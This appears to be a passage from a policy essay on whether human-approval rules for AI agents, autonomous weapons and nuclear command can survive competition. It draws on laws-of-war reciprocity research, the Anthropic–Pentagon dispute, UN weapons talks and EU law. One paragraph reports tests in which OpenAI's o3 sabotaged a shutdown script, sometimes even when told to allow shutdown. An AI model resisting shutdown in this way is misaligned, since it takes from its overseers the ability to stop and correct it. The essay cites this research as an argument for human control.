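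Another reviewer, Chilton, in *Gaming the Laws of War*, thinks the best illustration is German prison camps in the Second World War, where 57% of Soviet prisoners died but only about 4% of those from the Western powers, which had ratified the same convention as Germany. The example is weaker than it looks because, according to Morrow's *Order within Anarchy*, the Soviet government offered to follow the older Hague rules on prisoners and Hitler rejected the offer. A shared treaty might have made little difference to a government that wanted those prisoners dead.

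Morrow also expected a state that saw an advantage in breaking a rule to break it early, and the timing of violations supports this. The risk of a first violation fell by more than half within the first month of a war. Only nine serious violations began after more than a year of restraint on both sides, and in five of those neither side was clearly ahead. This doesn't fit the common idea that a losing side breaks the rules out of desperation. If the same pattern holds for confirmation rules, they would be most at risk soon after someone sees an advantage in dropping them.

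### Violations that nobody ordered

Compliance varied more by issue than by anything else Morrow measured. It was best on gas, followed by ceasefires, conduct at sea, bombing, the protection of cultural property, the treatment of the wounded and the treatment of prisoners. It was worst on the treatment of civilians.

Morrow's explanation is "noise," meaning violations by individuals that their government did not order. A soldier can't use gas unless his commanders give it to him, but any soldier with a rifle can shoot a civilian or a man trying to surrender. The enemy may then be unable to tell whether the government ordered the violation. If it retaliates for one that the government didn't order, both sides can slide into violations that neither government wanted.

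Governments can reduce noise by disciplining their own troops, but this takes effort and they lose the soldiers they punish. In Morrow's model of discipline, a government monitors its soldiers closely enough to deter every violation when monitoring takes little effort, and doesn't monitor them at all when it takes a lot. Real governments are less extreme, but they plausibly face the same incentive. Morrow and Jo (2006), in *Compliance with the Laws of War*, found that states were more likely to respond to violations by individuals than to violations ordered from above. Retaliation might persuade a government to control its troops, whereas a government that has chosen to break a rule has probably already considered the response. In the later IILJ draft, however, the difference between the two kinds of violation was too small to be reliable.

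Under a rule that a person must approve every agent action, thousands of employees could skip an approval, give one without reading the request, or allow a whole class of commands. A competitor who heard about such lapses couldn't easily tell whether the company had relaxed its policy or some engineers had ignored it. The cause would be clearer if the rule covered a few actions that only senior staff can authorize, or the default setting of a product, which the developer alone controls.

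Morrow gives only mixed support to Bell's hope that precise rules will hold better. When both sides had ratified a treaty, they responded about equally to clear violations and legally doubtful ones. But only ten of the cases under joint ratification were in real legal dispute, so the test was weak.

### How conduct at sea could score well

Conduct at sea had the third-best record of the eight issues in this ranking, even though the submarine rules collapsed in both world wars. This is partly because Morrow's category includes mining, the shelling of coastal towns, attacks on hospital ships and the seizure of merchant ships when a war begins. He also weighted cases by the quality of the evidence, not the scale of the fighting, so the long German campaign against British shipping counts no more than an equally well-documented war in which two navies barely met.

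Morrow's assumptions about missing evidence may also raise the score. If navies fought and the sources reported nothing about one side's conduct, he assumed that side had committed no violations. For prisoners, civilians and the wounded, he assumed occasional serious violations. But the ranking was similar when he left out these assumed cases, so they can't be the main reason for the score.

Some good compliance scores also reflect a lack of opportunity to break the rules. In the Second World War, Italy complied at sea against the Western Allies even while their submarines attacked its merchant ships. Morrow attributes this to Italy having no real chance to retaliate. Italy and Greece had similar records against Germany in the First World War. Neither country had sent its ships where they could attack the enemy's trade.

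Even so, it was probably easier to interpret the other side's conduct at sea than on land. Morrow (2014) points out in *Assessing Variation across Issues* that a ship's captain can break the rules at sea but an ordinary sailor can't. Yet this clarity helps only when both sides want the rule. Everyone understood that unrestricted submarine warfare was government policy rather than indiscipline.

The IILJ draft lists seventeen cases in which a side committed frequent, serious violations early in a war although the statistics suggested it would comply. Morrow judged that at least eleven of these violations favored the violator even if the victim retaliated. One was Germany's submarine campaign in the Second World War. Germany had little merchant shipping to lose, so it probably did better when both sides broke the rule (P) than when both kept it (R), and a British threat to sink German ships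 in return could not have made it comply.

The American submarine campaign against Japan was different. The United States relied on merchant ships to carry troops and supplies across the Pacific, so Japan could have hurt it badly by retaliating in kind, but Japan never used its submarines that way. Reciprocity can fail even when the victim has the means to retaliate, because the victim has to choose to use them.

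### Who could retaliate, and with what

If a state's drones began to attack without a person's approval, its enemy could let its own drones do the same, provided it had suitable drones and trusted their software. A weaker enemy might not meet either condition. When Italy bombed Ethiopian civilians in the 1930s, Ethiopia had too few aircraft to respond. Morrow's study includes cases where one side kept a rule while its enemy flagrantly broke it. In many of them, the side that complied had little means of retaliating. In seven others, all concerning the treatment of the wounded, Morrow thinks it chose not to retaliate.

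For reciprocity to work, retaliation would also have to hurt the state that first dropped human approval. Unapproved drone attacks might do so, because they could come faster or kill more of that state's civilians by mistake. But a state that lets its missile defenses fire without approval mainly protects its own ships and cities, and if the system makes a mistake, it may well shoot down a friendly aircraft or an airliner. The attacker has suffered no harm that it could repay by automating its own defenses. Reciprocity therefore does little to preserve human approval for the weapons where waiting for it is most dangerous.

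If Bell is right that human control makes weapons better, a state should keep its approvals whatever the enemy does. But the enemy would know this and would not believe a threat to drop them. In Morrow's model, a side that always prefers to comply cannot restrain the other by threatening to stop. Bell's rule would then last only among states that agreed with him about its military value.

Companies have even less to threaten each other with. When a competitor stops asking for approval, a company may lose customers to the faster product. It can drop its own approvals and win some customers back, but that leaves the competitor hardly worse off than when both kept the rule. The harm from unchecked actions falls largely on users and on people outside the market, such as those Michigan's unemployment system wrongly accused of fraud. Neither group can retaliate in kind, because they have no approval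 rule to drop.

This is the case in the model where P is close to R. Chilton identifies a similar limit in Morrow's theory. If states comply with treaties mainly because they fear retaliation in kind, it is hard to explain treaties that protect the climate or human rights. A government that tortures its own citizens does not directly injure the other signatories, and they would gain nothing by torturing their own citizens in response.

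Retaliation is also harder for companies to target than for armies. An army can usually direct its retaliation at the enemy that broke the rule. If a company has five competitors and one of them cheats, dropping its own approvals in response puts pressure on all five, and the four that kept the rule may then drop theirs too.

Companies do share some of the harm. A disaster caused by one company's agent could frighten customers away from all agents, or lead to regulation that every developer dislikes. Such shared losses would lower P and make the rule easier to keep. Liability would help more, because it also lowers T. In the case where outsiders bear most of the harm, if a court made each violator pay 1.5 per round, T would fall from 5 to 3.5 and P from 2.8 to 1.3. The threshold would drop from 0.91 to 0.23. Reciprocity would then work quite well, though mostly because of the court's penalty.

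Buyers have more power over a developer than its competitors do. A bank that buys an agent service can require human approval of large payments in its contract and stop paying if the supplier ignores the requirement. The bank is directly harmed by a violation and can act against the one company responsible. But such contracts protect only the approvals that buyers want, and many buyers want fewer.

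Competitors could also punish a violation in some other way, for example by ending a joint project. States seem to do this rarely in war. Morrow looked for signs that violations on one issue led the enemy to commit violations on another. Of 28 pairs of issues, only five showed even a weak connection, and in two of those the connection ran in the opposite direction. He thinks keeping issues apart limits the damage, since a breakdown over bombing needn't lead to the killing of prisoners. The same separation would be unhelpful for confirmation rules, because it would leave competitors to retaliate by dropping their own approvals, which is a weak punishment.

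Reciprocity can also mean more than retaliation. The Lieber Institute's *Why Reciprocity Refuses to Die* argues that soldiers who treat prisoners well do so partly because they expect the enemy, or the world, to recognize them as lawful and deserving of the same treatment. A company might keep its approvals for a similar reason, hoping that customers and governments will trust it. That motive could outlast competitors' violations because it doesn't depend on what they do, but outsiders must be able to tell a careful company from one that only says it is careful.

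### What verification could show

Arms inspectors have solved some hard verification problems. *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* (Fujimoto and Benz, 2026) describes two Soviet missiles that looked the same from the outside, only one of which a 1987 treaty banned. Inspectors told them apart by measuring the neutrons coming from their warheads, and experts on both sides could check such a measurement against an objective standard. Fujimoto and Benz say that AI has no comparable method for detecting harmful behavior in advance, and that techniques for looking inside neural networks are not yet mature enough to provide one.

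Human approval is harder still to verify, because the important part happens in a person's head. A better view of the agent's network would not show whether the engineer read the command. A logged click proves only that the software recorded an approval. The person may have clicked by reflex, or a script may have clicked for them. Other evidence can narrow the possibilities:

| Evidence | What it can show | What it leaves open |
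|---|---|---|
| A log that nobody can alter later | The system recorded an approval before the action | Whether a person gave it |
| A personal hardware key | Someone holding the key approved that action | Whether they read or understood it |
| Response times and workload | Some approvals came too fast for anyone to have read the request | Whether slower approvals involved a check |
| Planted bad requests | How often approvers catch them | How the same people treat real requests |

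Planted requests come closest to testing the check itself, and an auditor wouldn't need many. Out of 20, approvers as inattentive as Anthropic's testers would catch about three, while approvers as attentive as those in Yan's experiment would catch about 12. The auditor would have to stop the company from warning its staff and make sure that nothing dangerous could run. Even a high score wouldn't prove that someone had checked a particular approval.

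Competing companies could let an independent auditor do this, much as they let accountants see their books. Enemy states almost certainly would not, because a foreign inspector who planted false targets in a state's weapons system would learn how the system chose targets and how quickly the state's officers responded.

Product defaults are much easier to verify. Anyone can install a coding agent and see whether it asks before running a command, and developers announce major changes. In the model, L for a default is close to one round. L is far longer for what happens inside a customer's company, where outsiders may not learn until an accident that nobody was reading the requests. Developers could therefore make an agreement about defaults with some confidence. It would not guarantee much human checking, because users can change the settings, as many Claude Code users had already done.

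### Pledges that depend on rivals

Governments wrote reciprocity into the ban on gas. When Britain joined the Geneva Protocol in 1930, it declared that the protocol "shall cease to be binding" toward any enemy whose forces, or whose allies' forces, failed to respect it. France had made a similar reservation. Morrow records that after the Second World War began, Britain, France and Germany also publicly committed not to use gas.

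Some AI developers have written conditions about their rivals into their safety frameworks, which set out the precautions they will take as their models become more dangerous. The April 2025 version of OpenAI's Preparedness Framework allowed OpenAI to lower its own requirements if another developer released a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. OpenAI would first have to confirm that this had happened, judge that lowering its requirements would not meaningfully add to the overall risk, and publicly announce the change. It also promised to keep its safeguards "more protective than the other AI developer".

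The October 2024 version of Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy had a comparable provision. Anthropic wrote that it "might decide to lower the Required Safeguards" if another developer reached a dangerous level of capability without equivalent protections. It reasoned that its own contribution to the danger would then be small. It also said it would acknowledge the overall risk and press the US government to regulate.

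These documents dealt with severe dangers, such as help in making biological weapons, and not with approval prompts. They still show how developers have handled the problem of a less careful rival, but their conditions, unlike Britain's reservation on gas, don't threaten the rival. An enemy that used gas against Britain could expect gas in return, which gave it a reason to hold back. A developer that lowers its safeguards does its rival no comparable harm. OpenAI and Anthropic both justified the option of lowering theirs by arguing that their own safeguards would make little difference once someone else had created the danger. That argument about risk may be reasonable, but it gives the rival no reason to behave better.

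The consequences also affect different people. Britain's reservation released it from the protocol only toward an enemy that had broken the ban. A developer that weakens a safeguard in response to one rival could put all of its own users, and perhaps many other people, at risk.

OpenAI's promise to stay more protective than the other developer limits how far its safeguards can decline. Suppose one company's safeguards rate 10 and a rival's rate 5. The first company could go down to 6 but not to 5. If every developer made and kept the same promise, none could use a rival's conduct to justify becoming the least careful. But the limit depends on the least careful developer, which may not have made the promise. If a new competitor entered with safeguards rated 1, all the others could fall to 2.

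A pledge also reveals less when everyone feels obliged to make it. Chilton draws this lesson from Morrow's theory, in which ratification is useful because it shows which states are willing to accept a limit. If activists or powerful allies push reluctant governments into ratifying, ratification no longer shows who is willing. The same could happen if a government pressed every AI company to sign a pledge of human oversight.

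A developer could write a conditional pledge for approvals that avoids some of these faults. It might promise that its agents will ask a person before deleting a live database, as long as its two largest competitors' agents do the same by default, and that it will give three months' notice before any change. Competitors could check the default in an afternoon, and the notice would give them time to object before anyone gained an advantage. But the pledge would do little to deter a competitor that wanted to drop the approval anyway, because the only penalty would be that the others could drop it too.

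## Human approval in weapons and nuclear command

US policy does not require a person to approve each strike by an autonomous weapon. Directive 3000.09, the Defense Department's policy on such weapons, requires designs that let commanders and operators "exercise appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". The current version, from 2023, defines an autonomous weapon as one that, once activated, can select and engage targets without further action by an operator.

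Suppose a commander sends 20 drones to destroy enemy radars inside a ten-kilometer square over the next hour. If a person had to approve each strike, the drones would send up to 20 requests, each about a particular target. Under the directive, the commander's one decision might be enough, provided he knew what was in the square and how well the drones could recognize a military radar. He would be approving a plan with limits on area, time and type of target, but he would not review changes after launch, such as an ambulance parking beside a radar.

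How much judgment is "appropriate" has not been clearly defined, according to the Arms Control Association's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* (2026). Tan (2026), in *The Pentagon's Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don't Need an Overhaul*, writes that people also disagree about what "autonomous weapons" means. The directive's main safeguard is a review in which senior officials approve most autonomous weapons before development and again before deployment. Their approval covers a type of weapon rather than each later strike.

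In June 2026 the Senate Armed Services Committee proposed writing this policy into law. Under its draft of the annual defense bill, operators would have to be able to supervise a weapon, intervene, end an attack and take manual control. The weapon would have to record how it chose its targets, and the Pentagon would have to collect reports of failures and near misses. These provisions put a person on the loop, but they don't require anyone to approve a strike beforehand. The draft also urges the Pentagon to "maximize uses" of the technology. The bill was still pending on October 22, when the Center for American Progress' *Congress Should Put Commonsense Guardrails on Military Use of AI* called for the bill to include robust limits.

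Such a loose standard may well survive competition, because following it slows operations so little. Meanwhile, the Pentagon is organizing itself to use more autonomy. In June, President Trump ordered the military to adopt AI faster (Weaver, 2026, *Trump orders military to accelerate use of artificial intelligence*). In the fall, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth proposed an Autonomous Warfare Command, and two months later an internal memo set near-term deadlines for it (Vincent, 2026, *Internal Pentagon memo sets near-term deadlines to firm up Autonomous Warfare Command*). If Legro is right about military culture, officers in such a command will come to plan around weapons that don't wait for human approval.

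### The dispute between Anthropic and the Pentagon

The Pentagon began using Claude in military operations in 2024, according to a court order reproduced by The Volokh Conspiracy (2026). Anthropic's terms prohibited using Claude for "lethal autonomous warfare" and "mass surveillance of Americans". In January 2026, Hegseth told officials to put "any lawful use" language into AI contracts. US law did not ban autonomous weapons, so the new language would have allowed Claude to run them.

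Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026) summarizes what followed, mostly from the court's opinion:

- February 24: Hegseth meets Dario Amodei and gives Anthropic until February 27 to accept "all lawful uses".
- February 26: Anthropic refuses.
- March 3: Hegseth determines that using Claude in the department's systems creates a "significant supply chain risk".
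- March 6: the department's chief information officer orders staff to remove Anthropic's products within 180 days.
- August 27: a federal court in California sets aside one designation of Anthropic, which Hegseth had made under a narrower law.
- September 25: the federal appeals court in Washington upholds the exclusion under a broader 2018 law, by two votes to one.

At the February meeting Hegseth also said he might invoke the Defense Production Act and designate the company as essential to national security, according to *Developments in Anthropic Challenges to Department of War Supply Chain Risk "Designation"*.

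Amodei did not object to fully autonomous weapons in principle. In *Statement from Dario Amodei on our discussions with the Department of War* (2026), published on the day of the refusal, he stressed how widely the military already used Claude. He wrote that fully autonomous weapons "may prove critical for our national defense", but that today's AI was "simply not reliable enough" to power them, and he offered to help the Pentagon make it more reliable. His argument for keeping people involved was that they catch errors, so it will weaken if the models make fewer of them.

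NTD's *Federal Appeals Court Allows Pentagon to Designate Anthropic as a Supply-Chain Risk* reports that the Pentagon said it didn't intend to use Claude for either purpose. The Pentagon objected to a supplier having the final say. Emil Michael, an under secretary, wrote that Anthropic could change the model's guardrails. He added that an Anthropic executive had questioned a contractor's use of Claude in a sensitive operation abroad, which made him doubt that the software would keep working. Anthropic suggested that this was a misunderstanding and said it had no remote "kill switch". In *AFPI Responds to Federal Court's Ruling*, Thayer (2026) defends the Pentagon with a similar argument, that a military can't plan around a vendor that reserves control over lawful uses.

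The war with Iran probably made the judges more cautious. When they refused in April to suspend the designation, they weighed one company's financial losses against judicial interference in military purchasing "during an active military conflict", according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*. In September the majority held that the 2018 law covers a supplier who restricts a product for good reasons as well as one who sabotages it. Judge Karen Henderson dissented, warning that any replacement for Anthropic would have to accept the secretary's demands or risk the same designation.

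Unlike a bank that writes human approval into its contracts, the Pentagon wanted the restriction removed and could punish a supplier for keeping it. Amodei (2026) wrote in *Where things stand with the Department of War* that the penalty applied only to work done directly under the department's contracts. But a competitor that wants those contracts now has a strong reason not to ask for similar terms. Nothing in the case shows that the Pentagon has used Claude in a fully autonomous weapon.

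### Attacks too fast to judge

Suppose a ship's radar detects ten missiles 30 kilometers away, traveling at one kilometer per second. They will arrive in 30 seconds. An officer who takes five seconds to approve each interception could approve six of the ten before the missiles hit, and the last few of those approvals would come too late for an interceptor to reach its target.

Instead of approving each shot, an officer can turn on a weapon's automatic mode and watch for mistakes. Navies have defended ships this way for decades, with Aegis and similar systems. The Pentagon's directive on autonomous weapons waives senior review for many supervised systems that defend crewed ships and bases. Militaries never firmly required human approval of each shot from these systems, so the lack of it is weak evidence that approval requirements erode.

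Approval under this kind of pressure may also protect very little. In 1988 the American cruiser *Vincennes* shot down an Iranian airliner and killed all 290 people aboard. A person approved the shot, but the crew thought the aircraft was descending toward them when the ship's Aegis system had correctly recorded it climbing.

A missile heading for a ship has nobody aboard, and few harmless objects behave like one. Attacks on people are much harder to judge. A soldier may be wounded or trying to surrender, and a man with a rifle may be a farmer. The attacker can also usually choose when to strike, so waiting a minute for approval often does little harm. The argument from speed therefore supports automatic missile defense far better than it supports drones that hunt people. But the two cases can overlap. For example, soldiers may use an automatic gun to protect a trench from drones, and enemy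 infantry may then arrive behind the drones.

### Jamming and the wars in Ukraine and Iran

An ordinary attack drone sends video to its operator by radio, and the operator steers it to the target. If the enemy jams the signal, a drone that needs approval to strike can only fly home, land or crash. The enemy can therefore make obeying an approval rule a greater military disadvantage, much as Britain did with the submarine rules when it armed its merchant ships.

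Drone makers in the war in Ukraine have found two ways around jamming that keep a person involved. One is to connect the drone to its operator by a fiber-optic cable that unwinds as it flies. Jamming doesn't affect the cable, but the cable limits the drone's range and can snag or break. The other is to let the operator pick a target on the screen, after which software steers the drone for the last stretch even if the video feed cuts out. The operator still chooses the target but may no longer be able to call off the attack. A third solution, letting the drone search for its own targets, removes the person from the choice.

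The evidence for that third kind is thin. Activists say that drones able to strike independently have appeared in a few cases but not on a large scale, according to ABC News' *Nations at UN talks on AI killer robots agree to more talks* (2026). Since they want a ban, they have little reason to understate the problem. In his February statement, Amodei called the weapons in use in Ukraine "partially autonomous". Confirming a particular case would be hard even with the wreckage, because a person may have selected the target even if the software was able to.

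Humans still seem to choose targets after more than four years of full-scale war with heavy jamming on both sides. This is some evidence against the view that competitive pressure will erode human approval. But it may only mean that drones are still bad at telling a tank from a tractor, in which case the human role could shrink quickly once they improve.

The US military has confirmed that it used "advanced AI tools" in the war with Iran and says that humans make the final decisions, according to Fox News' *US military confirms use of 'advanced AI tools' in Iran conflict*. The claim about human decisions is the military's own assurance, and it doesn't establish how long each person had, what they could see besides the software's recommendation, or how often they rejected it. If software proposed 1,000 targets a day to ten officers on eight-hour shifts, each target would get less than five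 minutes of one officer's attention. Officers could then approve every strike without examining many of the targets closely.

### The UN talks of November 2026

Governments have discussed autonomous weapons for more than a decade under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW). They added a ban on blinding lasers to the treaty in 1995. Its 128 parties decide by consensus, so any one can block a proposal. UN Secretary-General António Guterres wanted them to start negotiating binding rules in 2026, and they met in Geneva that November for a review conference.

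Most states wanted a binding rule on autonomous weapons. Stop Killer Robots' *98 States support a legally binding instrument on autonomous weapons* counted 98 supporters halfway through the week. Austria, Belgium, Brazil, Ireland, Mexico, New Zealand and Panama led the effort and wanted a treaty within a year, according to Bot Mutiny's *UN Autonomous Weapons Treaty Talks Collapse in Geneva* (2026). Reuters' *States Agree to UN Talks Aiming to Regulate 'Killer Robots' by 2028* (2026) reports that the United States, Russia and Israel, all major arms producers, opposed them.

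*Russia and the United States block legal rules on AI weapons* (Løvold, 2026) describes how the text weakened over the last two days. Løvold works for Lex International, which campaigns for a treaty.

| When | What the draft proposed |
|---|---|
| Thursday evening | To "negotiate" a protocol, with "consider and formulate" as an alternative |
| Friday afternoon | To negotiate a "framework protocol", a term few delegates understood |
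| Friday night | To negotiate an instrument with "binding and non-binding elements" |
| Saturday, about 2:00 a.m. | To "negotiate, by consensus, an instrument, including prohibitions and restrictions" |
| Saturday, by 3:30 a.m. | To "elaborate" an instrument, with no mention of prohibitions |

Russia reportedly refused to accept the word "negotiate". The final text gives governments until 2028 and leaves open whether the result will be binding. The meeting's Swiss chair, Julien Thoeni, called it a significant achievement, while a diplomat from a country that wanted new laws told Reuters it was "disappointing but could have been much worse".

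Supporters of a treaty on autonomous weapons could negotiate one in another forum, without the countries that object. Governments did this with anti-personnel mines in 1997. That treaty greatly reduced the use of mines, but the United States, Russia and China never joined. In 2025 Estonia, Latvia, Lithuania, Finland and Poland gave notice that they were leaving, because they feared Russia and did not want to go without a weapon it still had. If the main producers of autonomous weapons stayed out of a treaty, it could lose members in the same way, starting with those that have the most dangerous neighbors.

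Even a binding treaty might not require approval of each strike. The seven countries wanted to prevent or limit killing by machines "without human control or accountability", and a commander who sets tight limits and answers for the result might provide both.

### The argument that restraint would be a mistake

Some analysts are glad that such talks fail. Dodge and Hochberg (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence Arms Control Would Be a Disastrous Mistake*, argue roughly as follows:

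1. China will accept limits on AI only if it expects to gain an advantage from them.
2. American courts and agencies would make the United States obey a treaty, while the Chinese Communist Party could ignore one at home.
3. Inspectors couldn't detect the cheating, because the same model can write a legal brief in the morning and a phishing campaign at noon.
4. So an agreement would slow down only the side that kept it.

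They cite Germany's violations of the Treaty of Versailles and Soviet violations during the Cold War. They want the United States to deny its adversaries chips, software and talent, and to develop its own AI as fast as possible, instead of relying on treaties. They disclose that Claude largely wrote the article's middle section, which contains the argument about inspections.

Dodge and Hochberg are mostly right about verification, at least for human approval, since an enemy can't see whether an officer approved a strike. But their argument is about treaties that limit AI in general. A country can require its own officers to approve strikes without any treaty, and it can still buy faster chips. Whether the approval requirement puts it at a disadvantage depends on how much the delay matters in a given kind of fighting and on whether Bell is right that human control makes weapons better. Dodge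 and Hochberg don't examine either question.

They also choose their historical examples selectively. A government that breaks one agreement may still keep another that suits it. The German government that broke the Treaty of Versailles mostly kept the ban on gas, because it saw little to gain from violating it.

One of Dodge and Hochberg's own examples supports keeping a person in control. They describe tests by Palisade Research in which OpenAI's o3 model sabotaged a script meant to shut it down in 79 of 100 runs. When the researchers explicitly told it to allow the shutdown, it still sabotaged the script in seven. The tests were contrived, but an army would want to be sure that a weapon running on such a model would stop when ordered. Dodge and Hochberg treat the results as a reason to control the spread of AI, and say little about what the results mean for the country that fields it.

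### Why nuclear launch is different

In November 2024, US President Joe Biden and Chinese President Xi Jinping agreed that humans, not AI, should control the decision to use nuclear weapons. France, Britain and the United States had made a similar commitment in 2022. *Artificial Intelligence and the Future of Strategic Stability* (Horowitz, 2026) lists these four countries, but not Russia, as having promised to keep AI out of key nuclear decisions.

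These are political statements, and US law adds only a little. In the defense act for fiscal year 2025, Congress declared it US policy that AI should not compromise the principle of requiring "positive human actions" to carry out a president's nuclear decision. The Senate committee's 2026 draft would prohibit the use of AI for any "decision to initiate the launch or detonation of a nuclear weapon", according to the Arms Control Association. Members of both parties had sought such a ban in 2023. The draft omits Senator Kirsten Gillibrand's proposal to ban AI from nuclear targeting as well.

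This rule largely meets the conditions Lamberth and Scharre set out. Only nine countries have nuclear weapons, and an understanding among the countries with the largest arsenals would cover nearly all of the warheads. Nobody has used a nuclear weapon in war since 1945, so requiring a person's approval slows nothing down on an ordinary day. A mistaken launch would be irreversible and would probably destroy the country that launched, too.

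Every nuclear power also has reason to fear a false alarm. In 1983 the Soviet early-warning system showed an American attack, and the officer on watch, Stanislav Petrov, correctly reported a malfunction. Attacks are so rare that most alarms from even an excellent system would be false. Suppose a system catches 99% of real attacks and gives a false alarm on one day in 100,000, or about once in 270 years. If the chance of a real attack on an ordinary day is one in a million, about ten alarms out of eleven will be false. Horowitz points out that developers would also have to train an AI warning system on simulated attacks, because there are hardly any real ones.

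If a crisis raises the chance of an attack that day to one in a thousand, the same alarm will be right 99 times out of 100, and a leader who waits may lose the weapons needed to respond. A missile takes about half an hour to fly between Russia and the United States, and one launched from a submarine near the coast may take less than 15 minutes. In 2019 two American defense scholars, Adam Lowther and Curtis McGiffin, argued in War on the Rocks that new weapons were leaving so little time to decide that the United States might need an automated response system.

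The Soviet Union built Perimeter, which came close to being an automatic nuclear retaliation system. Accounts differ, and it may never have been fully deployed. According to most accounts, if it detected a nuclear attack and got no answer from the General Staff, it would pass launch authority to local commanders and send out the order to strike. Such a system can be dangerous, but it also gives leaders a reason to wait before launching, because they know that retaliation will follow even if they die.

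Submarines hidden at sea give them the same reason without requiring them to hand any decision to a machine. Horowitz argues that the more confident a country is that its weapons would survive a first strike, the less likely it is to take dangerous risks with AI. The pressure from short warning times is therefore strongest on countries with small or exposed arsenals. The United States has little need to yield to that pressure as long as its submarines stay hidden, though better AI surveillance could make them easier to find.

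The human approval rule is more likely to become a formality than to disappear. A president with ten minutes to decide and an AI system reporting an attack with 99% confidence may approve a launch almost automatically. The promises cover the decision to use nuclear weapons, but Petrov's job was to judge whether a warning was real, and a country could give that job to an AI system without breaking those promises. Horowitz suggests agreements on keeping people involved in early warning, which the United States and China might both want because neither would gain from an accidental war.

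## Whether law can keep a person in civilian decisions

A government can punish a company for dropping human approval, whatever the company's rivals do. In the repeated game with payoffs of 5, 3 and 1, the first company to break the rule gains 2. A fine of more than 2 would remove that gain if it were certain to be imposed, even for a company that gives no weight to future payoffs.

Fines are rarely certain. If a regulator catches one violator in twenty, the fine has to be more than twenty times what a company saves by breaking the law to deter it. The European Union's AI Act sets a maximum of €15 million or 3% of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher, for most breaches of its rules on high-risk systems. A company with a turnover of €10 billion risks a fine of up to €300 million, but at odds of one in twenty its expected fine is at most €15 million. If its human reviewers cost €20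 million a year, it could save money by breaking the law, unless lawsuits or bad publicity cost it more than the difference.

Governments also compete to attract companies. Even if a law treats every firm in a country alike, the country could weaken it to help them all.

### What Article 14 requires

Article 14 of the AI Act deals with human oversight of "high-risk" systems, which include many used in hiring, credit scoring, education, medicine and public administration. The text in the European Commission's *Article 14* requires developers to design these systems so that people can oversee them effectively while they are in use. As far as is appropriate and proportionate, the people assigned to this must be able to:

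- understand what the system can and can't do, and watch for faults
- remain aware of automation bias
- interpret the output correctly
- disregard, override or reverse the output
- stop the system safely, with a stop button or something similar

None of these requires a person to approve an action before it happens. Suppose an employer uses an agent to reject 5,000 job applicants. A recruiter who understands how the agent works, can reverse its rejections and can switch it off might satisfy Article 14 without approving any of the rejections. That recruiter would be on the loop rather than in the loop. Oversight must match the system's risks and autonomy, so a regulator could demand more in some cases, but an employer could dispute how much. Most ordinary coding agents fall outside the high-risk category, so Article 14 would not have prevented the change in Claude Code's default.

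The exception is remote biometric identification, such as software that recognizes faces in a crowd. If a stadium used it to find banned fans, nobody could act on a match until at least two competent people had separately confirmed it. If each person misses 20% of false matches and they judge independently, both will miss only 4%, but if the second person copies the first, both will miss 20%.

The law's explanatory notes make copying easy. The two people can come from the same organization, and one can be the system's operator, according to the text published by the law firm Mishcon de Reya. Under the notes, it could also be enough for the system's logs to record both checks automatically. The requirement doesn't apply to police, border, migration or asylum work where it is disproportionate under EU or national law. A false match in that work can lead to an arrest or a deportation, so the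 exemption covers some of the cases where a second opinion would matter most.

How much Article 14 achieves will depend on how regulators test compliance. *How to Test for Compliance with Human Oversight Requirements in AI Regulation?* (2025) describes a range from simple checklists to expensive experiments that measure whether oversight works. A checklist can establish that a stop button exists, but not whether anyone would press it in time, which an experiment could test. Companies under pressure to cut costs will probably prefer the checklist, and if regulators accept it, a company will be able to comply even if the person overseeing its system never catches a mistake.

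### A delay in the name of competitiveness

Companies don't have to comply with Article 14 yet. It will apply to stand-alone high-risk systems, such as hiring software, from December 2, 2027, and to AI built into regulated products, such as medical devices, from August 2, 2028, according to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 14*. The original dates were August 2026 and August 2027.

The European Parliament approved the change in June 2026. Its press release, *AI Act* (2026), described the aim as supporting companies while keeping the law's main provisions. The Council, which represents the member governments, gave its final approval by the end of the month, according to EUbusiness' *Final green light for simpler, streamlined EU rules on artificial intelligence* (2026).

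The delay also had a practical reason, because the official technical standards were late. A company that follows these standards can presume that it complies with the law. The standards bodies missed deadlines in April and August 2025, and by October 2026 they had published only one of the standards for high-risk systems, according to the European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), a timeline that its research service keeps up to date. The Commission had first proposed that the rules start once the standards were ready, and no later than the new dates, which suggests that the late standards were a real reason for the delay.

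But supporters of the delay also spoke of "protecting Europe's competitiveness", as Raposo (2026) points out in *A Frozen Clock and a Frozen Problem*. She thinks the AI Act overregulates, and complains that the changes were mostly cosmetic and that "Brussels only bought (itself) more time." Advocates of strong oversight could take some comfort from that complaint, since the wording of Article 14 didn't change.

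The delay will still have some lasting effects. If a high-risk system was on the market before the start date, the AI Act generally covers it only if its design later changes significantly. Systems that public authorities use have a separate deadline. A private employer that installs hiring software in 2027 may therefore be able to use it for years without Article 14's safeguards.

### Decisions that software makes alone

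An older European law comes closer to requiring a human decision. Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), in force since 2018, gives people the right not to be subject to a decision based solely on automated processing if it has legal or similarly significant effects on them. Refusing someone a loan or a job can have such an effect.

The GDPR makes three exceptions, allowing a company to automate the decision if automation is necessary for a contract with the person, if the person explicitly consents, or if a law authorizes it and protects the person's interests. Under the first two, the person can still demand human intervention, explain their side and contest the result. The GDPR therefore often offers human review only afterward, to people who ask, so if 2% of refused borrowers ask, employees will review only those refusals.

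EU law restricts decisions based "solely" on automated processing, which gives companies a reason to add a token reviewer. Crootof and colleagues list this kind of regulatory arbitrage, in which companies arrange their affairs to escape a stricter rule, among the ways law can encourage a human in the loop. In response, European regulators have said the reviewer must have the authority and competence to change the decision. In 2023 the EU's highest court went further in a case about Schufa, a German credit agency. It held that producing a credit score can itself be an automated decision if a lender "draws strongly" on the score, even though the lender formally makes the lending decision.

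In November 2025 the European Commission proposed loosening Article 22 of the GDPR, in a separate bill from the one that delayed the AI Act. The change would let a company automate a decision needed for a contract even if a person could have made it. For example, a bank's automated loan decisions could no longer be ruled unlawful simply because its loan officers could have made them.

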